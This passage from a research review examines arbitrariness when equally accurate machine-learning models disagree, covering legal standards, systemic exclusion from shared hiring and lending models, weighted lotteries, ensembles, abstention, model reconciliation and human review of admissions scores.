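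One traditional protection against arbitrary decisions is to require officials to give reasons. *Witnessing Arbitrariness* discusses *Roncarelli v. Duplessis*, a Canadian case about a restaurant owner who lost his liquor licence after he posted bail for Jehovah's Witnesses. The paper argues that requiring reasons restrains arbitrary power by making officials answer publicly for what they do. This works well against an official who acts on a personal grudge. A defendant assessed by a predictive model would also need to know how easily a different sample of training records could have reversed the prediction.

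US constitutional law offers two relevant standards. Under rational-basis review, a government rule must have a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. A tool that predicts reoffending better than chance would probably pass, and so would every equally good alternative, because courts apply the test to the rule and not to the result for one defendant. Due process seems more promising because it also concerns whether the government followed a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. A defendant could argue that a fair procedure must reveal how unstable a prediction is, but Cooper and colleagues left the due process implications to later work. Creel and Hellman suggest that rationality review can help "smoke out" illegitimate purposes, though the Supreme Court opinion they quote uses that phrase about strict scrutiny, a far more demanding test. Checking a model's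 rationality can also miss bad motives, because an official could choose, from several equally accurate models, the one that most harms a disfavoured group and defend the choice by citing its accuracy.

Private companies have no general legal duty to decide rationally. In theory, a lender that turns away good customers should lose business to its competitors. But choosing one of several equally profitable models wouldn't put a lender at a disadvantage, so competition doesn't protect an applicant whom some of those models would approve and others would reject.

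Under US credit law, as Black and colleagues described it in 2022, a lender had to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. It had to justify its whole way of making decisions only if someone showed that its practices disadvantaged a protected group. Black and colleagues see these laws as evidence against Creel and Hellman, because the laws seem intended to prevent arbitrary lending even where borrowers can go elsewhere. The evidence is mixed. Congress did intend the Fair Credit Reporting Act to protect people from "inaccurate or arbitrary information", but that concerns what goes into a credit report, not which of several good models a lender uses. The duty to explain refusals also serves other purposes, which Creel and Hellman list.

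Credit scores show why the issue is hard to settle by law. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale take this as a sign that many assessments are arbitrary. Some of the difference could arise because the bureaus hold different records, in which case each would have a reason for its score. If the bureaus had the same records and equally accurate models, a consumer with a low score from one could fairly ask why a lender relied on that score.

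Employment law may help some applicants indirectly. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) examines hiring under Canada's anti-discrimination laws and finds little earlier legal work on the arbitrariness that arises when equally good models disagree. Such laws protect people from unequal treatment based on group membership. A complaint that a tool makes more arbitrary predictions for women than for men would therefore fit them better than a complaint from one applicant whose result could have been different under an equally good model.

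Some private companies make decisions that resemble a government's. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) considers platforms that use models to remove posts, often under pressure from copyright, national security or other laws. It argues that an arbitrary removal misapplies the rules on freedom of expression, and that undue harm to one person is a violation even if the system works well overall. The argument is stronger when a law requires the platform to act, because the state shouldn't be able to avoid its duty to give reasons by having a company decide.

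An ordinary lender has less power to harm people, since an applicant can try another one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think this does little to reduce the first lender's duty to have good reasons. Creel and Hellman think the lender has no such duty, but they agree that there is a problem if all the other lenders refuse the same person.

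## Repeated exclusion and the case for deliberate lotteries

Someone turned down by one lender for a poor reason can usually try another. Creel and Hellman think the real wrong begins when the other lenders would also turn that person down, because they use the same model or trained their own models on the same data. They object to this systemic exclusion even if no lender, considered alone, wrongs anyone.

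They argue only briefly that losing access to a whole area of life is bad. Someone no employer will interview may be unable to develop her abilities, may have too few options to run her own life, or may end up at the bottom of a social hierarchy. Moral theories differ on which of these matters most, but at least one is objectionable under many of them. The harm is greater when more employers reject the person and when the opportunity is more important.

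A harm this serious needs a justification. If a model identifies good workers, employers can at least say that it serves their aims. They can't say this of a model that Creel and Hellman imagine, which rejects everyone who attended Williams College because the few Williams graduates in its training data happened to be terrible employees. Creel and Hellman add that when exclusion is severe, even a model's usefulness to employers may not justify it. They therefore object to the exclusion itself, and arbitrariness matters only because it removes one possible defence of it.

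This argument applies better to equally good models than their argument about single decisions does. Suppose two models serve employers equally well and only one of them rejects Alice. Because employers want to hire good workers, each has a reason to use one of the two models, but that aim is no reason for all of them to use the one that rejects her. Similarly, Creel and Hellman say that when credit bureaus' scores diverge, there would be no non-arbitrary justification for letting one bureau's scores dominate the market.

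### How a shared model concentrates rejections

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all five. If the employers share a model, they all reject the same 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. Out of 10,000 qualified applicants, all five employers would reject 2,000 if they shared a model and about three if their mistakes were independent.

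| Wrongful rejections out of five | Shared model | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 32.8% |
| One | 0% | 41.0% |
| Two | 0% | 20.5% |
| Three | 0% | 5.1% |
| Four | 0% | 0.6% |
| Five | 20% | 0.03% |
| Average per applicant | 1 | 1 |

Applicants average one wrongful rejection each in both cases. Independent mistakes affect more people, since 67% of applicants get at least one wrongful rejection, compared with 20% under the shared model. But almost all of that 67% still get an interview somewhere. If one rejection sets a person back a few weeks and five end her career, the independent models do much less harm.

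An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same 20% error rate in both cases. The error rates could also be equal across protected groups. The auditor would miss systemic exclusion because it depends on whether different employers reject the same people.

### How often models fail the same people

Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Many buy their tools from the same supplier. Creel and Hellman cite a 2021 report that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, used HireVue to screen candidates. Even rival suppliers may train on the same data if only a few datasets are cheap and available. In medicine, for example, US studies of deep learning have drawn patients disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York.

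In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ran early tests of whether shared components lead to shared failures. They divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the failures were independent. For the five employers with a shared model, this ratio would be 20% divided by 0.032%, or 625. On three datasets common in fairness research, training the models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups.

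Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Sharing one doesn't always make failures more concentrated. Adding a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model led to more shared failures than retraining the whole model for each task.

The ratio can be misleading on its own because it measures how concentrated the failures are, not how many people they affect. If the five employers' shared model wrongly rejected only 1% of qualified applicants, the ratio would rise from 625 to 100 million, though far fewer people would be shut out.

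Newer studies find that language models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a different set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

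Two models could give the same wrong answer without having learned from the same data, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. This possibility matters for explaining why the models agree, but an applicant whom both misclassify is affected the same way whatever the explanation.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. A high correlation can therefore come from events that nobody could predict, as well as from a shared bias.

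In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence on hiring. They gave ten language models from different companies pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which candidate to call back. They ran each comparison 20 times, alternating the order of the candidates. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be systemically excluded.

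Bone and colleagues tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase seems to have come from better judgement, because the models agreed more about skills, job history and degrees. One candidate has to lose each comparison, and a candidate whom nine models reject for weaker qualifications has little reason to complain.

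Older candidates, however, were excluded more often than younger ones (20.1% versus 14.5%), even though the researchers gave both groups the same qualifications and changed only names and graduation dates. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training. When employers' biases differ, an older applicant can hope to find a fairer employer, but that is less likely if most of the models employers use share the same bias.

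Some of the 17.3% of candidates counted as excluded could still get a call. Suppose every model chose a certain candidate in nine of its 20 runs. She would count as excluded, yet if ten employers each asked a different model once, she would have a 99.7% chance of at least one call. Because these models answer partly at random, they can spread opportunities without anyone planning it.

### What variety does for applicants

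If employers used different models, fewer applicants would be rejected everywhere, but some still would be. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. With one shared model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Some of the 20% were poor fits for the job, so that figure is not a rate of wrongful exclusion.

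An interview also does not guarantee a job. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. Because the number of jobs is fixed, changing the models mainly changes who misses out. Applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher when all the firms used one model, since the people that model favoured had many offers to choose from. However, this measure of welfare leaves out everyone who got no job.

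Variety in firms' decisions also favors people who can apply widely. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one when the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. Each independent decision gives an applicant another chance, but someone with a full-time job or young children may not have time to apply to many firms.

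*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using a single algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It also finds that concerns about agency conflict, because a single algorithm may leave people too little power to improve their results honestly and too much power to game the system. The fixed number of jobs partly supports the doubt about exclusion. But a simulation of one round of hiring can't show whether the same people miss out in every round, which would turn bad luck into the kind of harm that concerns Creel and Hellman.

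Employers may have their own reasons to want variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when several employers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each employer alone. Kim and colleagues' simulation results partly support this. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen one. But they did best with the latest models, whose better accuracy outweighed the fact that their errors were more alike than those of a random selection.

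### Drawing a model for each decision

Creel and Hellman want governments to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but they doubt that this would be enough if the remaining companies trained on the same data. They also see no practical way to find everyone a model misjudges and correct those decisions, since a method that could identify those people wouldn't have misjudged them. They instead recommend a proposal from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues to keep a collection of good models and draw one at random for each decision.

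In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model selects all of them except Juan, another all except Alice, and a third all except Bob and Carmelita. Creel and Hellman give the models' accuracies as 99.99%, 99.99% and 99.98%, but one mistake in 1,000 means 99.9% accuracy, and two mean 99.8%.

The correction doesn't affect their argument. If every employer used the first model, Juan would never get an interview. If each employer picked one of the three models at random, Juan, Alice, Bob and Carmelita would each have a two-thirds chance of an interview at every employer. The chance of five employers all rejecting Juan would be (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, but the average number of mistakes would rise from one per 1,000 applicants to 1.33. Picking only from the two best models would not reduce accuracy, and the chance of all five rejecting Juan would be about 3%.

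The draws have to be separate for each employer. If a supplier drew one model for Juan and sent its decision to all five employers, he would still face either five rejections or none.

The remedy helps some of the four loan applicants described earlier but not others. Slightly more than half of the lender's 101 models would refuse Carla. If five lenders shared one model drawn at random from the 101, the chance that all five would refuse her would be about 50%. If each lender drew its own model, the chance would be about 3%. Ben would have repaid his loan too, but all 101 models would refuse him, so drawing among them wouldn't help him.

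This is a serious limitation, because Creel and Hellman's own examples of arbitrary rules come from accidents in the training data. If every model in the collection was trained on the same few bad employees, every model might reject Williams graduates. To give those graduates a chance, employers would need models trained on different data, or a lottery that doesn't depend only on the models' predictions.

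### Lotteries as a way to respect claims

The philosopher John Broome offers a reason to use lotteries that holds even when models are reliable. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply it to algorithmic decisions in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. On Broome's account, a person has a claim to something when fairness requires that she get it, for instance because she needs or merits it. Fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

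This is easy to do with money, which can be divided, but not with a kidney. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either of them leaves the other's claim unmet. A lottery at least gives both patients a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. When claims differ, he favours a weighted lottery. If cᵢ is the strength of one person's claim, that person's chance of winning a single item is

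cᵢ / Σcⱼ

where the sum covers everyone with a claim. If three people have claims of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, their chances are 40%, 30% and 30%. With several items, the organiser draws one winner at a time and recalculates the chances for those who remain.

Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions. Everyone with a claim must have some chance of being selected, and that chance must be higher for people with stronger claims. Selecting everyone above a threshold breaks both conditions, since an applicant who narrowly misses it has no chance and is no better off than one who misses it by a wide margin. Vredenburgh (2025) also uses Broome's account in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* to argue that thresholds are sometimes unfair and that lotteries would be fairer.

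The argument for lotteries applies only when people compete for something scarce. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court should judge each defendant on the evidence, not in comparison with other defendants. This matches the earlier distinction between comparative and non-comparative complaints. When models are evenly divided about a defendant, Broome's account gives the court no reason to toss a coin.

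One objection to Broome's rule is that it gives weak claims too much weight. Suppose one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has a 1% chance. If these figures measure the strength of their claims, a weighted lottery would sometimes give the kidney to the second patient. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that this would be very unfair to the patient with the stronger claim.

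Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. Suppose 200 people apply for 50 places. The 25 with the strongest claims get places outright, and the next 50 enter a weighted lottery for the other 25. This avoids Hooker's extreme cases but brings back thresholds, though the jump at the cut-off is smaller than if the top 50 were simply chosen. The person ranked 75th has roughly an even chance of a place, while the person ranked 76th has none.

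### What a lottery costs

One objection to lotteries is that they give places to people with lower scores and so waste information. When the lottery draws among good models, the loss is limited, because the expected error rate is the average of the models' error rates. If every model's error rate is within one percentage point of the best model's, the average is too. Averaging the models' predictions may be more accurate, but it rejects the same people every time.

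Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records. They imagined a programme with places for a quarter of the people and calculated what share of those selected would otherwise have stayed out of work for at least a year. Selecting the people with the highest scores gave an average of 63.3%. Giving half of the places to the top scorers and allocating the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

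They also tried a lottery based on disagreement between 11 models trained on different samples of the records. Anyone whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got a place. The others' chances were proportional to the number of models that ranked them there. With random forests, this assigned about a third of the places by chance and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. With single decision trees, which disagreed more, it assigned nearly three-quarters of the places by chance and lowered the rate from 62.9% to 61.5%.

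Whether losses of this size are acceptable depends on what the places are for. A drop of 1.4 points means about 14 of every 1,000 places go to people who would have found work within a year anyway. That loss seems modest in a job-search programme, but it might be too large if each place were an organ transplant.

In return, fewer people are rejected by every decision-maker. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, a partial lottery that lowered expected usefulness by 2% cut the share of such people by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers.

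### How many equally useful selections exist

Choosing the highest scorers is only one of many ways to get equally good results. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and four ways to choose one of the others, so 60 possible selections are equally useful. With 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and 25 places, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to select 21 qualified people and four unqualified ones.

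These huge numbers are of limited help to a decision-maker, because nobody can identify the equally useful selections without knowing who is qualified. Picking 25 of the 100 people at random would give an average of 12.5 qualified people, not 21. The count shows that a model's selection isn't uniquely good, but not that a lottery would do as well.

The study's hospital simulation is more informative. Jain and colleagues trained many nearly equal models to choose 250 of 1,000 patients for a care programme. About 320 of the patients were qualified, meaning they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. A typical model selected about 219 of them and left out 101, or 32%. Some qualified patients had to miss out because there were only 250 places.

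The models mostly left out the same people. Every model left out the same 10% to 30% of the qualified patients, depending on how the researchers varied the models. At 30%, nearly all the qualified patients left out by one model would have been left out by all the others. If a hospital had drawn one of these models at random, the patients whom every model left out would still have had no chance of being selected.

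Raffling places near the cut-off reached a slightly wider range of patients than the best of the four ways of varying the models. With the raffle, about 87% of places went to qualified patients, compared with about 88% without it. When the programme had 500 places and 550 qualified patients, the raffle lowered this share by about two percentage points.

### Whether lotteries are only for ties

Broome disagrees with people who accept lotteries between equal claims but think that a stronger claim should always win. If fairness gives two people equal chances when their claims are equal, he finds it implausible that one of them should lose every chance because her claim is very slightly weaker. Vredenburgh adds an argument aimed at selection criteria that are arbitrary and highly standardised, the two features that worry Creel and Hellman.

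Broome's reply may not persuade someone who thinks that even a small difference in need should decide who gets a kidney. But this person has another reason to accept some lotteries, because a small difference in scores often isn't evidence of a difference in claims. If one applicant scores 0.51 and another 0.49, and retraining the model would often reverse their order, the two are tied on the evidence, and the employer doesn't know who has the stronger claim. This reasoning supports a lottery among applicants near the cut-off, but not one that includes everybody.

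### What the public thinks

Many people dislike settling such cases by chance. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 US adults. They first explained that equally good models can make different mistakes, and checked that respondents had understood. Each respondent then considered one of eight uses of AI, from detecting tumours and selecting people for tax audits to upgrading airline passengers and removing fake reviews.

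Respondents rated the fairness of the system before and after learning that a second, equally good model sometimes disagreed with the first. They then made eight choices between randomly paired ways of handling the disagreements. The options included asking a human expert, training a more complex model, keeping the original model's prediction and choosing at random. Some options added a small cost, such as $5 to the price of an airline ticket.

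Respondents chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was one of the two options, but chose randomization only 27.9% of the time. Randomization was significantly less popular than every alternative except automatically giving the person the bad outcome. Respondents also tended to reject keeping the original model's answer, which is what happens when a developer never looks for disagreement, but they usually preferred it to randomization.

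Learning about the disagreement did not significantly change the overall fairness ratings. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the system's decisions fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use AI at all rose by 0.13. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the ratings would have been lower if they had told respondents that a respondent's own result might depend on the choice of model.

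The survey is good evidence that an employer can't assume people will welcome a lottery. It is weaker evidence against the lotteries that Jain, Creel and Wilson propose, because several of the eight tasks don't involve sharing out anything scarce. A lottery shouldn't decide whether a scan shows a tumour, and Broome's account doesn't suggest that it should. Randomization was more popular for tasks that offered a reward than for those that imposed a punishment. Before seeing the list of options, respondents often suggested it for airline upgrades, where there are more passengers than seats.

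Meyer and colleagues didn't find out why people disliked randomization. Respondents may have assumed that a human expert would have information the models lacked, in which case asking the expert is sensible. Public approval of lotteries doesn't settle whether they are fair, but it matters more here than in most moral arguments. Broome sees a chance of receiving a good as a partial substitute for the good itself, and that chance is a poor substitute if the losers find it insulting.

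### An announced lottery and an unnoticed seed

An announced lottery differs from an unnoticed random seed in the chances it gives people, in its openness and in the reason for using it. A developer who trained one model with a random seed could still claim to have held a lottery already, because Carla had about an even chance of approval before training. Ganesh and colleagues separate the two cases by using "randomness" for arbitrariness that someone controls on purpose. Vredenburgh defends lotteries against the objection that they are no better than other arbitrary ways of choosing.

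The organiser of a lottery can give equal chances to people with equal claims, but a random seed gives people whatever chances the data and training method produce. Two equally qualified applicants might have chances of 90% and 50% because one resembles more of the people in the training data, and someone like Ben has no chance. The seed also fixes every decision for as long as the model stays in use, while a new lottery would give Carla another chance if she applied again next month.

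People can also check an announced lottery. An employer can publish the rules before anyone applies and let an outsider make the draw. If a developer doesn't announce the random seed before training a model, they could keep retraining with new seeds until the model rejected a particular person, then present the result as chance. Publishing the seed afterwards wouldn't reveal how many others the developer had tried.

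An employer that holds a lottery can tell an unsuccessful applicant that it left the decision to chance because it had more good candidates than places and couldn't distinguish between them on the evidence. A developer who overlooked the other models can't give that reason, and neither can the lender that never noticed its models were tied.

Announcing a lottery isn't enough to make it fair. If an employer picks one model at random from 100 that all reject Williams graduates, those graduates have no chance. An employer that picks a model this way should therefore also publish how many applicants every model would reject.

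## Ways to reduce arbitrariness and their costs

Drawing a new model for each decision spreads arbitrary results more evenly, but each prediction remains as weakly supported as before. Other methods try to make the predictions more stable.

### Averaging and voting

A developer can train many models and use their average score. Long and colleagues proposed this for models that fairness corrections had made less consistent. Suppose two developers each train *m* models on the same data, with the same method but different random seeds, and average the scores with equal weights. For any one person, the probability that the two averages differ by at least ν has an upper bound:

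P(difference ≥ ν) ≤ 4e^(−ν²m/2)

The bound falls exponentially as the number of models grows, but it is very conservative. For a difference of 0.1 and 30 models, it exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out, and getting it below 5% takes about 880 models. Far fewer are enough in practice, because averaging *m* independent scores divides their standard deviation by √m, which is about 5.5 for 30 models.

To test this, Long and colleagues built ten ensembles of each size from random forests that they had corrected for group disparities. On the Brazilian exam data, the least steady scores became about as steady as those of the uncorrected forests once each ensemble had 30 models. On records of US high-school students, 17 models were enough. The ensembles also kept the group disparity low, though Long and colleagues could not prove that averaging always does so. Averaging removed the arbitrariness that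 the corrections had added, but the arbitrariness of the original forests remained.

Even when someone's score is steady, their yes-or-no prediction can change if their average score is almost exactly at the threshold. Long and colleagues' guarantee for yes-or-no predictions requires such people to be extremely rare. If a developer wants two ensembles to agree about all of 1,000 people, the guarantee provides no assurance when even one person in 2,000 could have an average close to the threshold, however many models each ensemble contains.

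Majority voting has the same weakness. If 60% of all possible models would flag a defendant, a vote among 101 independently trained models has a 98% chance of flagging them. But if only 51% would, the vote has a 58% chance of flagging them, which is hardly steadier than a single model.

Both methods require more computing, which Long and colleagues consider a serious limit for large models. Singh and Castillo object that ensembles are also harder to interpret. An inmate checking an ensemble's vote would have to redo 101 sums instead of one.

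### Declining to predict

Cooper and colleagues built ensembles that abstain when their models disagree too much. The simple version gives the majority's prediction for anyone whose self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum, and leaves everyone else to another procedure. With 101 models and a minimum of 0.75, the ensemble makes a prediction when the split is 87 to 14 (a self-consistency of 0.759) but abstains when it is 86 to 15 (0.745).

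This rule makes it almost impossible for two runs to give someone opposite predictions, since at least 87 of the 101 models would have to predict one outcome in the first run and the other outcome in the second. Chance can still affect whether the person gets a prediction at all. If 14% of all possible models would give someone the minority prediction, slightly more than half of runs will produce a prediction and the rest will abstain.

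On the Adult data, the ensemble had an error rate of 8%, about half that of single random forests (17%). Part of the improvement comes from abstaining on difficult cases, so not everyone benefits. But the models had an error rate of nearly 40% for the people the ensemble abstained on, which is not much better than a coin toss and is a good argument for abstaining.

The main drawback is the share of cases left over, which would be almost half with random forests on the COMPAS data. A lower minimum would leave fewer cases but allow more mistakes.

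The two-stage version abstains less often because each of its members is a majority vote among many models, and the abstention rule counts those votes. On the Adult data, 14% of its predictions were wrong, partly because it made predictions for more of the difficult cases.

The simple ensemble would abstain on the defendant whom 60% of single models would flag, because about 40 of its 101 models would dissent. If each member of the two-stage version were an independent vote among 101 models, only about two members would dissent, and the ensemble would make a prediction. The real increase in agreement is smaller, because the models inside each member learn from the same redrawn sample. Since the evidence about the defendant is the same in both cases, high self-consistency in a two-stage ensemble shows that the procedure is repeatable, but doesn't show that the data strongly favour one answer.

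Abstention can also affect groups unequally. On the Adult data, the simple ensemble abstained more often for men, whose predictions were less consistent, and the two-stage version reduced the difference. For New York mortgages, abstention rates were roughly equal for Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants. Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining more often for one group is better than giving that group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions.

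That is reasonable if the alternative procedure is good. A loan applicant may be better off if an experienced officer reviews his application, but a two-month wait for that review would give him a new reason to complain.

### Correcting models where they disagree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use disagreements between two models to improve them. The developer decides how far apart two scores must be to count as a disagreement, and what share of people the models may disagree about. The developer then splits the people the models disagree about into those who score higher under the first model and those who score higher under the second.

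As explained earlier, at most one model's average score for each of these sets can match the share of people who actually had the outcome. The developer picks a set large enough to measure that share reliably, shifts the scores of a model with the wrong average for that set until the average matches, and then compares the models again. Each correction reduces the model's mean squared error, so the process must eventually end, and it ends only when few disagreements remain.

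In the earlier example of two calibrated models, if a difference of more than 0.1 counts as a disagreement, reconciliation gives everyone with exactly one of the two features a score of 0.50. The models then agree about everyone, but these people's scores are exactly at the threshold.

People with neither feature keep their score of 0.35 under both models, although only 20% of them reoffend. Reconciliation doesn't correct this error because the models never disagreed about these people. It also makes the models miscalibrated, because the only people who still score 0.35 have a 20% risk. Recalibrating the scores would fix this, but comparing the two models wouldn't show that it was needed. Roth and colleagues say explicitly that their procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be correct.

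Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the few people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. Kasey gains nothing from knowing that the models agree about 99% of other people. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is better for the person, which is practical for an institution if there are few such cases.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets, including COMPAS and Adult. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged more than 2,800, and it nearly always reduced disagreement to zero. However, they counted two scores as disagreeing only if the scores differed by more than 0.2. Scores of 0.45 and 0.60 would therefore count as agreeing, even though they lead to opposite predictions at a threshold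 of 0.5. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, address this problem by taking into account the decisions that people will base on the models when reconciling them.

A developer with more than two models has to reconcile them one after another, and the order affects the result. Behzad and colleagues got a mean squared error of 0.146 on the Adult data with one order and 0.155 with another. On the COMPAS data, ambiguity differed by more than 0.1 between some orders. If the developer picks the order at random, as their method does, the result again depends partly on chance.

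They also prove that when one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciliation passes much of that accuracy on to the other model. But the proof covers only groups that make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population, where ε is the difference that counts as a disagreement and α is the share of people the models may disagree about. In their experiments, ε was 0.2 and α was 0.05, so the proof covered only groups that make up at least 97% of the population, which excludes every minority. To cover a group of 20%, a developer would have to set both values far lower, which requires more data.

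In January 2026, Haghighat and colleagues tested three methods on sets of 25 models with similar accuracy. Their version of reconciliation starts with the pairs of models that disagree most. In each pair, it moves the worse model's scores towards both the actual outcomes and the average of all 25 models, and keeps the change only if it reduces error on held-out data. Local patching corrects one model at a time. For each person, it finds the most similar people in the held-out data and adjusts the person's score if the model's scores for those people are mostly too high or mostly too low.

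The table shows how each method changed the disagreement rate and accuracy, compared with averaging the 25 models' scores. The disagreement rate is the share of people whose scores from two models differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs of models.

| Prediction task | Patching: disagreement | Patching: accuracy | Reconciliation: disagreement | Reconciliation: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
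| Reoffending (COMPAS) | −19% | −1.8% | −99.8% | −0.7% |
| High income (Adult) | −40% | −0.5% | −99.7% | +0.3% |
| Moving home | −21% | −0.8% | −91% | +1.0% |
| Long commute | −22% | −4.2% | −96% | +2.6% |

Reconciliation clearly makes models agree with each other with little loss of accuracy. This is weaker evidence that it makes predictions less arbitrary, because the table compares models that the researchers had deliberately made to agree. A better test would repeat the whole procedure with 25 new models and compare the two final predictions for each person. Long and colleagues did something close to this when they compared ten separate ensembles. The table also can't show whether reconciliation works better than averaging, because averaging doesn't change the 25 models and so can't reduce their disagreement.

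Haghighat and colleagues' third method, outlier correction, reverses a person's label in the training data if the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it, then retrains the models. This is sensible if the label is a clerical error. But the method can't distinguish a clerical error from a correct label for someone like Ben, the loan applicant whom all 101 models would refuse even though he would repay. If the training data included such a borrower, the method could record him as having defaulted and erase evidence that the models were wrong about people like him. On its own, the method didn't consistently reduce disagreement.

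### Choosing a model for a stated reason

A developer can also keep the models separate and give a reason for choosing one. According to Behzad and colleagues, Black and colleagues propose that developers set criteria a model must meet, such as a minimum accuracy or similar true positive rates across groups. A lender could then tell a rejected applicant that it chose its model because the model treated groups more equally than others with the same accuracy.

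A good reason for choosing a model can rule out many alternatives without settling the choice. Singh and Castillo searched for models with small gaps between groups in Catalonia and still had 78, which disagreed about roughly 30% of inmates. The predictions for those inmates would depend on which of the 78 models the prison picked.

The chosen model may also look fair on one dataset but not on another. Before Singh and Castillo searched for models with smaller gaps, their models had an average gap in false positive rates of 30 points on the training data but only 2.5 points on the test data. Much of the change may come from differences in how they assembled the two samples, but the gap in one set of records can still be a poor guide to the gap in another.

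Searching through many models makes this problem worse. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of five points, and measuring each gap on a limited sample adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the smallest measured gap will be about zero. A developer who picked that model could honestly report that it showed no disparity in testing, but it would have a five-point gap in use. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the developer would test all the models on the same people, which makes the errors less independent. The developer can correct for this by measuring the chosen model again on records not used to choose it.

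Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so that an inmate is flagged only if every model flags them. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. Each score still comes from a single list of weights, so the prison can explain it, although different inmates' scores may come from different lists.

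Compared with the average of the models from before the search for smaller gaps, this rule reduced the false positive rate on the test data from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Among the 1,881 people in the test data, that means about 200 fewer false alarms and 77 more missed reoffenders. The exchange is worthwhile if a missed reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. RisCanvi, the tool the prisons now use, missed 84% of reoffenders in the same data, so the rule would still catch far more of them.

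The rule's results depend on how many models the developer happens to find. If 2% of acceptable models would clear an inmate, a random set of 78 has about a 79% chance of including at least one that does, and a set of 780 almost certainly includes one. A longer search can lower people's scores but never raise them. Since the models mostly disagreed about inmates close to the threshold, raising the threshold for everyone might have had a similar effect with less effort. The rule also can't be used to share out something scarce, because there may not be enough of it for everyone favoured by at least one model.

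### Whether human review absorbs the problem

Institutions often answer worries about arbitrary predictions by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tested this at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, and each turned its predictions into scores from 1 to 10.

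For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of two models would supply the score that admissions officers saw. The officers didn't know which model had produced it. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, by up to six points. The random choice let the researchers compare applicants whose higher score was shown with applicants whose lower score was shown.

The higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Larger differences between the two scores didn't produce consistently larger effects. The researchers conclude that the results rule out effects of more than about one percentage point.

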